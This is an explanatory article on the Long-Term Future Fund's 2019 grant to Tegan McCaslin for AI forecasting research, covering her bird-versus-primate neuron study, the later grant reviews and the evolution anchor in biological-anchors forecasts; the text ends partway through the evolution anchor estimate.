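# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 Grant to Tegan McCaslin for AI Forecasting Research

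## The application and the reasons for funding it

In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recommended a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, a researcher who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, to conduct "independent research into AI forecasting and strategy questions" (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Three of the five projects in her application compared animals, or the evolution that produced them, with machine learning.

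The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of four funds that Effective Altruism Funds ran. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The funds let donors pool their gifts and leave the choice of recipients to small committees of fund managers. The LTFF's managers were volunteers with other jobs. In 2020, the fund described its aim as improving the long-term course of civilization, mainly through grants that address global catastrophic risks such as advanced AI and pandemics. The outgoing managers recalled in their farewell statement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, that few other funders made grants in AI safety when the LTFF began in 2017. The fund closed in August 2026. According to EA Funds, it had by then made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

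Katja Grace, co-founder of McCaslin's former employer AI Impacts, describes it on her website as a long-running project on empirical and conceptual questions that bear on AI forecasting. One of the main subjects in that field is AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach some high level of ability, such as matching humans at most work. Nobody can measure a timeline directly, so forecasters look for indirect evidence in expert surveys, trends in computing power, or biological evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence. McCaslin's comparative projects look to evolution for evidence, as did the study of bird and primate brains she did at AI Impacts before the grant.

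### How the round came about

The Long-Term Future Fund initially offered about $400,000 in total, with a deadline of 7 February 2019. It invited applications from individuals and small teams who needed more than $10,000 but less than about $100,000. The first example in the original call was a person who spends a few months on an open problem in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) or AI strategy, and writes a few blog posts or makes some videos about it. McCaslin's application fits that description closely.

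Then a donor unexpectedly gave the fund about $715,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who later wrote up McCaslin's grant, announced that the Long-Term Future Fund now had roughly $1.2 million to give, more than it had granted in its history. He also announced that people could apply until 24 February, which he described as a one-week extension, though it is given as two weeks in the April write-up. He said the extra money would allow, among other things, many more grants to smaller projects and individuals.

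Habryka explained the selection process in the comments under the April write-up. The managers put every application in a spreadsheet, and each manager and adviser scored it from −5 to +5, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. They then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one person favored, followed up with applicants and referees, and revised their scores. Some managers disliked the result, and Habryka thought the method favored proposals that everyone found vaguely good and nobody was excited about. Late in the round they switched to a second method, which let each manager allocate a share of the budget largely at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed the choice. The switch changed the list only by adding one grant and dropping another.

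The managers recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150, out of almost 100 applications by one commenter's count. Six of the grants, including McCaslin's, were for exactly $30,000, so the size of hers is weak evidence of how the managers rated her. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that made the payments, still had to check each recommendation for legal and practical problems, and it did not approve two of them. The Long-Term Future Fund's official payout page, *April 2019* (2019), lists McCaslin's $30,000 among the remaining 21 grants, which total $875,150. The page gives the payout date as 21 March 2019, although the April write-up still described all the grants as recommendations awaiting checks.

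### What McCaslin proposed

The application named five projects and said that she would pursue some of them, "including (but not necessarily limited to)" the following:

1. Does AI acquire its capabilities in the same sequence in which biological evolution produced them?
2. How tractable is long-term forecasting, that is, can anyone do it well enough to be worth the effort?
3. How much computation did evolution use to produce intelligence?
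4. How do the capabilities of AI systems compare with those of insects?
5. What do AI researchers think about timelines, beyond three people whom the application identifies only as Paul, Dario and Jacob?

McCaslin planned to choose from the list after a short period of generating more ideas and a few hours of pilot work on each candidate. She would judge them by importance, tractability and neglectedness, the three criteria that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. She was also looking for senior AI strategy researchers to work with or under, and expected her focus to depend on whom she found. She argued for funding such work because few people worked full time on AI strategy questions that had no immediate bearing on policy. She also argued that some useful research on existential risk from AI fell between technical safety work and governance.

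Only the first two projects had plans, which were in a short document linked from the application. The first plan is more ambitious and is the only one that connects the grant to biology.

McCaslin started from the premise that the order in which AI systems gain abilities affects how dangerous their development is. For example, a system that learned long-term planning before it learned to predict people's reactions would pose different problems from one that learned them in the opposite order. If researchers knew which orders were likely, they could prepare for them. Evolution provides one complete record of abilities appearing in sequence. If the early part of that record resembled the history of machine learning so far, the later part might indicate what would come next.

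To find out whether the two histories do resemble each other, she proposed to work as follows.

McCaslin would first take a range of organisms with simple behavior, from plants up to bees, and use published studies to list what each one does. She would record behaviors, such as finding a way back to a nest, without trying to infer the underlying abilities, such as memory. She doubted that anyone could easily score these organisms by ability, and she pointed out that the same difficulty applies to AI systems, which researchers also know mostly through their performance on particular tasks.

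Next she would sort the behaviors by type and look at how often complex ones occur in organisms at different points on a biological scale. The obvious scale is the number of neurons, or nerve cells, in an animal's brain. She also mentioned other features of the brain, evolutionary time, the strength of selective pressure and the time an individual takes to develop. She would need more than one scale because plants have no neurons and would all score zero on neuron count.

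She would then apply the same procedure to AI, categorizing the tasks that models can do, grading them by complexity, and plotting them against model size, training computation, and the time researchers had spent on the problem. Model size corresponds most naturally to neuron count, and training computation to evolutionary time. Research time matters because people choose what to train models on, so a skill may appear early in AI simply because many researchers worked on it.

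That leaves two sets of curves to compare. The simplest way to compare them is to find the point on the biological scale at which each kind of behavior becomes common, find the same point on the AI scale for each matching kind of task, and see how well the two resulting rankings agree. A fuller comparison would also include the shapes of the curves, such as whether complex behavior becomes more frequent steadily or in jumps as the scale grows.

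McCaslin was frank about the project's weaknesses. Matching tasks would be partly subjective, because the things people train models to do correspond poorly to the things organisms evolved to do. No published table establishes that recognizing a photograph is as complex as recognizing a flower, so someone has to decide, and that decision affects the curves. The biological data might also be thin, since she would depend on published observations, which often describe behavior superficially and may not exist for many kinds of behavior. Some of the scales, particularly selective pressure and research time, were hard to quantify. She thought she could probably produce some comparison, or else a firmer statement that the two histories could not be compared, but she also saw a "decent chance" that no compelling case would emerge in either direction.

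These problems compound one another. An analyst who uses judgment to grade the tasks and fill gaps in the data, and who also picks the scale, could make two loosely similar histories look alike or unlike. The plan also assumes that a match in the early stages would persist into the later ones, which no amount of data on plants and bees could establish. McCaslin treated the usefulness of any result as an open question that she or others would need to do more work to settle. She expected many of the obstacles to appear early, when she could still change the project or drop it.

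The second plan addressed forecasting itself. Evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a research program on forecasting, suggested that even very good forecasters could not predict geopolitical events accurately more than about two years ahead. McCaslin therefore proposed to collect predictions from the past 200 years that looked at least five years ahead, sort them by the strategy behind them, and see which strategies had worked in which fields. She would include "implicit" predictions, such as investments and marriages, because people have a stronger incentive to get those right than to be honest in a public forecast. The main risk was again the data, because a rich enough historical record might not exist.

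### Habryka's two reasons

The fund managers divided the write-ups among themselves, generally assigning each grant to the manager who most favored it, and Habryka wrote McCaslin's. He had told readers that he could have offered arguments for some grants that were easier to defend in public, but that he was trying to give his real reasons instead. His account of this grant is consistent with that, since a funder who wanted to impress donors would have focused on the research. Both of the considerations he gave concern McCaslin's position between jobs.

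The first was that it is easier to move someone who has already shown skill and earned trust into a new role than to find someone new. Habryka said this was roughly the advice that Y Combinator, a startup investor, gives founders. He applied it to what he called the X-risk network, the loose community of people and organizations working on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects. McCaslin had belonged to it for several years. He reasoned that an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust, whereas McCaslin could start trying out roles at once.

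This argument matters more when strangers are hard to evaluate, and the LTFF found it very hard to evaluate them in early 2019. Asked why the fund had turned applicants down, Habryka replied that some had good plans but that he could not assess the people behind them without spending time he did not have. He said this was probably why the list leaned toward people the managers had dealt with before. Applicants did not need to know Habryka personally, though. He had never interacted directly with about six of the grantees he wrote about, and he gave weight to referrals from people he trusted and to good judgment in public discussions. Still, a volunteer with dozens of applications to read could decide much faster about a known researcher than an unknown one. This is a reason to prefer McCaslin to a similar outsider, but it would apply equally to any trusted researcher looking for a position,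 whatever they meant to study.

Habryka's second reason was runway, meaning enough money to work for some months without a salary while looking for the right position. He wrote that a shortage of funding had for years kept salaries in the existential risk community low, so people whose jobs did not work out had few savings to live on while they considered what had gone wrong and tried out elsewhere. They slid into what he called an "emergency mode", putting short-term income ahead of research, learning new skills and thinking carefully about the next step. A grant would spare McCaslin that pressure while she did independent research and had trials at various organizations. Habryka made the point about hires in general and did not discuss why she had left AI Impacts.

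He used similar reasoning for another grant in the round, to Lauren Lee, who had left her job as an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. He argued that low salaries had left staff at such organizations without enough savings to recover and reorient after quitting. He would have preferred higher salaries, so that people could build up their own savings, and saw such grants partly as a way to make up for low pay. On that view, McCaslin's $30,000 resembles deferred salary as much as payment for research.

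The grant came with few conditions. Habryka noted that his descriptions of how he hoped grantees would use their money were meant to explain his thinking, not to bind them. Grantees had to spend the money "in some fashion" on the project they had applied for and respect any further legal limits. Because McCaslin's application offered an open-ended list of possible projects, almost any work on AI forecasting or strategy would have met the first requirement.

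Habryka had not looked into McCaslin's research in any depth, but the little he had read seemed promising to him. He found the method of one of her posts "quite exciting" and her work in general thorough and detailed. He added that this brief assessment "was not the reason why I recommended this grant." The comparison between evolution and machine learning was one possible use of the money, but he did not offer it as a reason for the grant. He did not discuss whether AI might follow the course of evolution, whether the five questions were the right ones, or whether McCaslin's plan for the first of them would work.

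Other grants in the same round were recommended for different reasons. Alex Zhu, another fund manager, recommended $30,000 each for three researchers because he found their research directions promising, and wrote that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, would assess their work. Habryka doubted the research direction of Alex Turner, a doctoral student who worked on limiting the side effects of AI systems, and said he would probably not have recommended that grant without the endorsement of other researchers whose judgment he trusted. In his write-up of McCaslin's grant, Habryka cites no outside assessment of her research and names nobody who would review the results. That is consistent with a grant meant to give her time for a job search, but it also left no agreed way to judge later whether the research had succeeded.

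Habryka wrote that if McCaslin applied again after six months for funding to focus on solo research, he would want to spend significantly more time reading her work and talking with her. He wanted to understand how she had chosen her questions and how exactly they related to forecasting technological progress in AI.

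## The bird and primate study that came before the grant

McCaslin's best-known research compares the intelligence of parrots and monkeys. AI Impacts published the full account, *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. McCaslin did the research, analysis and writing. The LTFF had not yet recommended her grant, so the grant did not pay for this work. Later that month, McCaslin summarized it for general readers in *Primates vs birds* (2019).

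She had already studied the brain as hardware. In March 2018, in AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, she estimated that the human brain contains about 850,000 km of nerve fibers (range 760,000 to 920,000 km). She combined fiber densities from rat brains with the measured shapes of human neurons. In a companion post, McCaslin (2018) explained that she wanted to know how much of a problem moving information would be for brain-like computers once they had enough computing power. She conceded that fiber lengths alone could not answer this.

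### Why compare birds with monkeys

The ancestors of birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago. Bird and mammal brains are still much alike in their lower parts, which mostly handle movement, bodily functions and daily rhythms, but they differ in the outer forebrain. Neurons in the mammalian neocortex form six horizontal layers, with vertical columns running through them. The corresponding tissue in birds, the pallium, has no layers or columns, and its neurons sit in clusters. McCaslin used "cortical architecture" to mean this arrangement of neurons. Anatomists long thought that birds had no cortex.

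Birds also have small, tightly packed neurons, so a parrot can have as many as a monkey with a much larger brain. This let McCaslin compare animals with similar neuron counts but different brain architectures. AI Impacts reasoned that if the monkeys did clearly better, it would suggest that primate brains have an especially good design, and that evolution's main difficulty was finding it. Similar results would show that at least two designs work. More speculatively, they might mean that workable designs are fairly easy to find once an animal has enough neurons or enough energy to run them, which would make hardware the bottleneck.

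Birds are also useful as evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Anyone who asks that question belongs to a species in which intelligence did evolve, so its evolution in primates is weak evidence that the process is easy. Its evolution in a separate line is much stronger evidence. However, biologists still debate whether the primate neocortex and the bird pallium evolved from a shared older structure, and both contain the same common type of excitatory neuron, inherited from an early vertebrate. The more of the design their common ancestor already had, the less independent the two cases are.

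If good designs are easy to find, AI developers may not need to copy the human cortex or discover an equally special structure. Progress would then depend largely on computing power, which forecasters can extrapolate more easily than they can predict new ideas. McCaslin did not draw these conclusions in the study. Its only direct comment on AI is in a footnote by a reviewer, who points out that people who estimate the distance to human-level AI also look at what systems can do and guess how intelligent they are. The reviewer considered McCaslin's survey an improvement on that approach.

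### How the survey worked

Few species had known neuron counts, and fewer still overlapped across the two lineages. Five primates qualified, but for three of them McCaslin found few reports of behavior. She chose these four animals:

| | Primate | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Large-brained | Squirrel monkey, 3.2 billion neurons | Blue-and-yellow macaw, 3.1 billion |
| Small-brained | Owl monkey, 1.5 billion | Grey parrot, 1.6 billion |

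The rook, a relative of the crow, would have matched the owl monkey just as well. McCaslin preferred the grey parrot because its lineage split from the macaw's about 30 million years ago, roughly when the two monkeys' lineages split.

Hardly any laboratory tests cover both birds and primates, so McCaslin relied on behavior in the wild. Earlier researchers had found that, among primates, the number of published reports of behaviors such as tool use and social learning correlated at 0.7 with laboratory results. McCaslin searched English-language journals for observations of each animal and its close relatives, and sorted what she found into eight categories. She left out anything that involved training or contact with humans. This excluded the experiments with Alex, a grey parrot, which are some of the best evidence of what grey parrots can do.

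She then wrote a summary of each animal's behavior in each category and, where she could, removed details that would identify the animal as a bird or a monkey. Participants rated each description against the others in its category for "cognitive complexity," a phrase she chose because people attach so many meanings to "intelligence." Participants also rated how much evidence each category provided, on a scale of one to five.

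Twelve workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, tried a pilot version with all eight categories. So did a panel of six: McCaslin, Katja Grace, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Chris Olah and Finan Adamson. McCaslin then cut the survey to four categories and gave it to 104 Mechanical Turk workers. She excluded those who had understood the instructions poorly, which left 77. AI Impacts reports a total of 83 participants without explaining the figure, which is probably the 77 plus the panel of six.

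### What the raters found

The table shows differences in average rating in the final survey. A positive number means the first animal scored higher, and an asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Category | Squirrel monkey vs owl monkey | Macaw vs grey parrot | Squirrel monkey vs macaw | Owl monkey vs grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7* | +3.6* | +0.1 | No tool use to compare |
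| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0* | +1.0* |
| Social dynamics | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9* |
| Care of young | Not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 | Not measured |

Tool use separated the animals far more than any other category. The two large-brained animals had almost the same tool-use scores, well above those of their smaller-brained relatives. Participants also considered tool use the most informative category. When McCaslin weighted the scores by importance, the large-brained animals scored higher than the smaller-brained ones, but neither birds nor monkeys had an advantage over the other. AI Impacts concluded that the data "weakly supports" the idea that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar cognitive abilities.

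The advantage of the larger brains disappears when tool use is excluded. The other categories contain five comparisons between a large-brained animal and its smaller-brained relative. The larger-brained animal scored higher in two and lower in three. None of the differences is statistically significant, and their average is close to zero. A survey of this size could have missed a true gap of half a point, but there is no sign of one in these results.

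Outside tool use, the significant differences were all between a bird and a monkey, with monkeys doing better on navigation and shelter and birds doing better on social behavior. For example, the macaw scored 1.4 points higher than the owl monkey on social behavior and 1.5 lower on navigation. The overall draw between the lineages therefore comes partly from differences that cancel out, and a different choice of categories could have put either one ahead. The decision to drop play as a separate category was debatable. McCaslin made it because the Mechanical Turk workers in the pilot found play uninformative, but the panel had rated it among the most important categories.

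This weakens the main conclusion, because the size comparison is a check on the method and only tool use passes it. If participants cannot tell an animal from a relative with twice as many neurons, it means little that they cannot tell birds from monkeys.

The tool-use scores also have problems. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so she followed the usual convention and treated the behavior as absent, although captive grey parrots do use tools. She suggested that both species might be too wary of unfamiliar objects to find uses for them, or that researchers might have missed rare cases because they had studied both animals far less than squirrel monkeys. She advised readers who disliked the convention to treat the two scores as lower bounds. She also warned that comparing an example of tool use with no tool use may have exaggerated the gap.

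Even if the scores are right, they describe only four kinds of animal. If two of the four use tools and neuron count has nothing to do with it, there is still a one in six chance that the tool users are the two large-brained animals. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would be rating the same four animals.

The panel's ratings offer some support for a wider effect of brain size. Its members ranked the owl monkey last in most categories and agreed fairly well that both large-brained animals ranked above the grey parrot. But the panel had only six members, including McCaslin, who had written the descriptions and knew which animal each one described.

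### Did the neuron counts really match?

McCaslin matched the animals by the total number of neurons in their brains. Most of a bird's neurons are in its forebrain, while a large share of a mammal's are in the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain that scientists once thought only controlled movement. The macaw therefore probably has more cortical neurons than the squirrel monkey, even though their totals are nearly equal. If intelligence depends on cortical neurons, equal performance would mean that the monkey gets more intelligence from each one, and that brain architecture does matter. AI Impacts discussed evidence that the cerebellum contributes to thinking in humans, but left open how much.

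Squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys may also differ less in neuron number than the counts suggest. Researchers had counted neurons in two animals of each species. The two squirrel monkeys had unusually large brains, averaging 30.2 grams, compared with 24.0 grams for 216 others, and the two owl monkeys had slightly small ones. Neuron count in primates rises roughly in proportion to brain size, so a typical squirrel monkey may have only about one and a half times as many neurons as a typical owl monkey. McCaslin's earlier analysis of laboratory tests on primates suggested that differences smaller than about twofold did not reliably affect measured intelligence.

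### McCaslin's own caveats

McCaslin acknowledged most of the study's other limits. She had not validated the survey against any other measure of animal intelligence. She trusted it mainly because of studies of people, in which spouses' ratings correlated at 0.6 with intelligence test scores, and ratings by strangers who had watched a short video correlated at 0.38. She proposed trying the survey on animals whose ranking is more certain, such as humans and chimpanzees. She also thought her coverage of behavior "fell well short of adequate in some categories." For the grey parrot, much of the data came from two sources by one author.

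Another caveat is that birds and primates share every brain structure outside the cortex, and some of those structures might be essential to intelligence. McCaslin thought this less likely because octopuses are intelligent without any of them. She also pointed out that no bird brain is larger than a small primate's. Flight may explain that, or the bird design may stop working well at larger sizes. If it does, equal performance between small bird and primate brains would reveal little about designs for large brains, which matter most for human-level intelligence.

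McCaslin wrote that even definitive proof that the two large-brained animals were smarter would not be a "knock-down argument" that many brain designs work. She thought the study mostly undermined the belief that primates are exceptional. She did find it interesting that evolution seemed to have achieved a lot by adding neurons instead of fine-tuning brains of a given size. That observation relies on the difference between large and small brains, so within this study it depends almost entirely on tool use.

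### How readers responded

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was less cautious. In *Neurons And Intelligence*, a Slate Star Codex post, he concluded that AI researchers had no particular reason to imitate the columns of the primate cortex, since birds did as well without them. He also concluded that if AI systems ever work like animal brains, their abilities should grow "linearly-ish" with available computing power, which he said increases tenfold every 5 to 12 years.

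The first conclusion is reasonable if birds and monkeys are equal neuron for neuron. The study can't support the second, because comparing two sizes of brain cannot show whether ability rises in a straight line, and nothing in the survey measured how much computation a neuron does. Alexander himself mentioned pilot whales as an awkward case, since by one estimate they have about 37 billion cortical neurons, more than twice as many as humans. He also quoted a review's conclusion that intelligence in mammals fits best with a combination of factors, including how densely neurons are packed and how fast signals travel between them.

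Several readers of the Slate Star Codex post were skeptical. One called the study interesting but doubted it had any relevance to AI, because too many speculative steps separated parrots from computers. The reader expected simple extrapolation from current AI systems and computing power to give better forecasts.

Another reader objected that animals have very uneven abilities. Some birds that seem generally unintelligent, for example, remember extremely well where they have hidden food. A commenter who identified as the study's author replied that the survey covered all areas of behavior for this reason, and that the four animals did not seem to have radically different specialties. The reader was not surprised, since the smartest birds, like many monkeys, live in trees and in complex social groups. This is a fair point, because similar ways of life could produce similar ratings even in animals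 whose brains differ in power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given McCaslin feedback on the study, reached a related conclusion that does not depend on parrots matching monkeys. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he argued that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. He reasoned that evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where simple ones would work nearly as well for human purposes.

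### Later views on neuron count

Alexander returned to the subject in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released as a recording in March. He still held that neuron count predicts animal intelligence better than most alternatives, including brain size and the ratio of brain to body. Crows and parrots were his clearest examples. But he counted only neurons in the cortex, whereas McCaslin had matched her animals by the number of neurons in the whole brain.

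Rethink Priorities, a research group that has studied neuron counts as part of its work on animal welfare, is more guarded, calling neuron count an imprecise indicator of how much information a brain can process. How fast neurons fire, how they connect and how closely they are packed also matter. Many neurons do specialized work, and larger bodies tend to need more neurons for sensing and movement, regardless of the animal's intelligence.

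Both views can be right, because a rough measure can sort animals well when their neuron counts differ by a factor of ten or a hundred but be of little use when they differ by a factor of two. McCaslin's study depended on the measure working for these smaller differences.

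## What came of the grant and how it was judged

In November 2019, eight months after the first payout, the LTFF gave McCaslin another $40,000. Oliver Habryka's explanation in the fund's November write-up contains the earliest public evidence of what she had done with the first $30,000. He wrote that she had sent the managers early drafts of two pieces of research. One compared evolution with current deep learning systems, which are large neural networks trained on data, and she planned to publish it soon. The other was about forecasting technology ten or more years ahead. The subjects match the first two projects in her application.

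Habryka thought both drafts were promising, and that the evolution draft was promising enough to be worth funding. He also said that McCaslin had worked with other researchers he trusted, and that he had received enough positive testimonials to be comfortable with the grant. Her research had not been his reason for the April grant, but it was now one of his main reasons, and he no longer mentioned runway.

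He had also said in April that he would look much harder at a second application for solo research, but his November explanation shows only part of that scrutiny. He had seen enough of the drafts to form an opinion and had heard from people who knew her work. He did not describe any conversation with her about her choice of questions, or explain how a comparison with evolution would improve a forecast.

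That omission is weak evidence that Habryka skipped the harder look. The managers had been busy with restructuring and fundraising, so he gave every grant in the round a short explanation and said he planned to write longer ones within weeks. He also cited testimonials for six of the other 14 grants. He warned two other grantees whose funding he was renewing, the software company Roam Research and the fiction writer Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, that they should look for money elsewhere after this round, but he didn't give McCaslin that warning.

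### The third grant and the unpublished draft

McCaslin received a third grant, of $80,401, in April 2021, which brought her total from the fund to $150,401. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report on that round contains the fullest public assessment of her earlier grants. Daniel Eth wrote that assessment as a guest manager, invited by the fund to serve temporarily under supervision. He supported the new grant mainly because of what she had produced with the first two. The main outputs he named were a report comparing bird and primate brains and a draft comparing evolution with deep learning.

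The first of these should not count as a product of the grants, because Eth's description fits McCaslin's bird and primate study, which came out before the first grant. If he meant that study, the draft is the only product of the two grants that he identified. Eth did not mention the work on long-term forecasting that Habryka had seen in 2019.

According to Eth, the draft compared how efficiently evolution and deep learning improve cognitive abilities, and examined whether the same tasks are harder to learn for both. The second question is close to the first project in her application. The efficiency comparison matters for forecasts based on evolution because, if deep learning gets more ability out of the same amount of computation, the computation that evolution used overestimates what AI developers will need.

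Eth described the questions McCaslin studied but didn't give her answers. Neither draft seems to have been published, and the evolution comparison was still unfinished more than 16 months after Habryka reported that she would publish it soon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether she found a common order of difficulty, or how strong her evidence was. The lack of publication doesn't show that she produced little, however. Two fund managers had seen the comparison at different stages and thought well of it, and Eth wrote that McCaslin had shared some intermediate work with senior researchers and received feedback.

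He liked her choice of questions. He thought academics would probably dismiss such work as too speculative because it requires subjective judgments and generalizes from very little data, and that few of them know both fields well enough to do it. Effective altruists had neglected it too. Evan Hubinger, another guest manager, also argued in the same report that evolution was important to study. He was explaining a $2,491 grant for work on how altruism evolved in humans.

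Eth also thought that McCaslin handled the subjective parts of the research well, that her evidence largely supported her conclusions, and that she understood its limits. His main criticism was that both projects had very few data points, so neither could support strong conclusions. He acknowledged that little data seemed to exist, but expected that more could be found and that searching for it would be worth the effort. McCaslin had anticipated this problem in her application two years earlier.

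The assessment deserves some weight because Eth had read the bird and primate report, though he had only skimmed the draft. But he was explaining why the fund should give McCaslin more money, in a report that the fund showed to grantees before publication. An unfavorable verdict was unlikely to appear there, since the fund had little reason to write publicly about an application it had rejected.

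Eth had reservations about the arrangement, too. He was not sure that independent research was the best option for McCaslin, and since this was her third grant he went through the usual risks:

- Independent researchers can drift away from the questions that matter to their field. Eth saw no sign of this in her case.
- They get little feedback on their projects or their skills. He thought McCaslin should share unfinished work more widely, for example on the Effective Altruism Forum.
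- Their work gets less attention because no organization passes it around. He believed that hers had received less than it deserved, and that many people who would find it useful did not know about it.

The last two risks come largely from not publishing. If only a few senior researchers have seen a draft, no one else can criticize it or build on it.

### What people outside the fund made of it

The April 2019 round was controversial from the start. The write-up drew more than 180 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some readers objected that the managers were funding individuals on too little evidence. They were particularly uneasy about funding people for independent research or self-development without a concrete project. This concern applied partly to McCaslin, who had named specific questions but was free to drop any of them.

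One commenter listed four grants that had drawn repeated objections in the discussion. Two of them, totaling $40,000, went to individuals the commenter did not name. More than one pair of grants in the round adds up to that amount, so it is unclear whether McCaslin's was one of them. The same commenter defended the round as a whole, arguing that the fund existed to find small, risky projects that individual donors could not find and large funders would miss. By that count, 20 of the 23 recommendations, with 73% of the money, were for such projects. This is a reasonable measure of how unusual the grants were, but it does not measure their quality.

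Habryka had already conceded that the list leaned toward people the managers knew, and said they lacked the time to evaluate strangers. When a reader of the November write-up asked why the fund made so many small grants, he replied that small projects were especially short of money. Larger funders, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy, concentrated on bigger grants to organizations. He thought the LTFF should fund projects that might grow until they had achieved enough for those funders to evaluate them more easily.

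These replies explain why the fund took risks on people with short public records, but they do not resolve the worry about evidence. Only the results could do that. The commenter who had tallied the objections singled out as useful the suggestion that the fund follow up with its grantees and publish what it learned.

Two years later someone outside the fund tried. Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, reviewed the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, by which time every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong (a discussion site where many AI safety researchers post) and the Effective Altruism Forum for each one, and mostly did not contact the grantees. He wanted most of the value of a full evaluation for a fraction of the time. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and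 rated the other 23:

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

(These are not the 23 grants that the managers recommended in April 2019. The number is a coincidence, since Sempere's come from two rounds.)

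Eleven of the 23 grants, which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as he expected. He spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Excluding the six grants he could find little about, 11 of the remaining 17 (65%) met or beat his expectations.

McCaslin's grant has no public rating. Sempere shared his individual evaluations with some of the fund's managers but published only two, of the video maker Robert Miles and of Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community center in Moscow. He worried that public ratings could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks and failed, and that his own mistakes could do a grantee disproportionate harm. These are good reasons, particularly for a review based on quick searches, but donors are left with an average and cannot tell which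 kinds of grant worked.

He was first inclined to treat a lack of public information as a sign of failure. But when he followed up with some grantees, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. His method would probably miss McCaslin's draft. A search under her name would turn up the bird and primate study much more easily, and an evaluator who overlooked its date could credit the grant with research it did not pay for.

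He also noticed that grantees with experience in what they proposed to do seemed to have done significantly better. This fits Habryka's preference for people with demonstrated skills, and McCaslin had done closely related research at AI Impacts. But the pattern is only suggestive, because there were so few grants and one person rated them all. It may also partly reflect the method, since people with a track record are probably easier to find online.

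### Later work on forecasting

McCaslin went on to work with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions. She is the first of nine authors on *Conditional Trees*, an FRI working paper from August 2024 (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024). The paper tests a way of finding useful forecasting questions about complicated subjects, using the debate over risks from AI as a case study.

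They asked experts to build "conditional trees," simplified diagrams of how the answer to one question should change the probability of another. For example, it will be decades before anyone can score a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, but some nearer event might raise or lower the probability a great deal. The method is meant to find questions about such events, whose answers forecasters can learn much sooner, and to measure how much the answers should change the long-term forecast.

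This work is close in purpose to the second plan in her 2019 application, but the researchers looked for near-term evidence about a distant outcome instead of studying old predictions. One of her co-authors, Philip Tetlock, had co-led the Good Judgment Project, the source of the evidence she had cited in that plan.

The LTFF supported some of the same people directly. According to its *July 2021* (2021) report, it contributed $200,000 to forecasting tournaments on existential risk run by Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov, and another donor covered a further $372,000. Karger also co-wrote the 2024 paper.

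In 2023 McCaslin also mentored Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt while they wrote *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), which concerns the third question on her 2019 list.

Habryka had hoped in 2019 that the money would give McCaslin time to find a valuable role in reducing existential risk. Her work at FRI fits that hope reasonably well. It deals with AI risk and long-range forecasting, both of which she had proposed to study, and she did it with a team, which may suit her better if Eth's doubts about solo research were right. It is much harder to say whether the grant helped her get there, because she already had relevant experience when she applied and later received two larger grants. The fund's reports do not describe the trials at other organizations that Habryka had expected the first grant to make possible.

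## What later work found on evolution's compute and insect learning

Other researchers later tried to estimate how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence and how AI systems compare with insects, two of the questions in McCaslin's 2019 application.

### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy after discussions with the foundation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano.

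Cotra measured computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A biological anchor is an estimate of the FLOP needed for advanced AI that starts from the computation done by brains or by evolution. Cotra used six and gave each a weight, which was her probability that it best described what training would take with 2020 methods:

| Anchor | Starting point | Median estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
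|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
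| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that training would take more than any of the anchors suggested.

The evolution anchor comes from multiplying three rough numbers:

- **Time.** The first animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
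- **Animals alive at a typical moment.** Cotra assumed 10²¹, based on estimates of 10²⁰ to 10²² for nematodes, a group of tiny worms.
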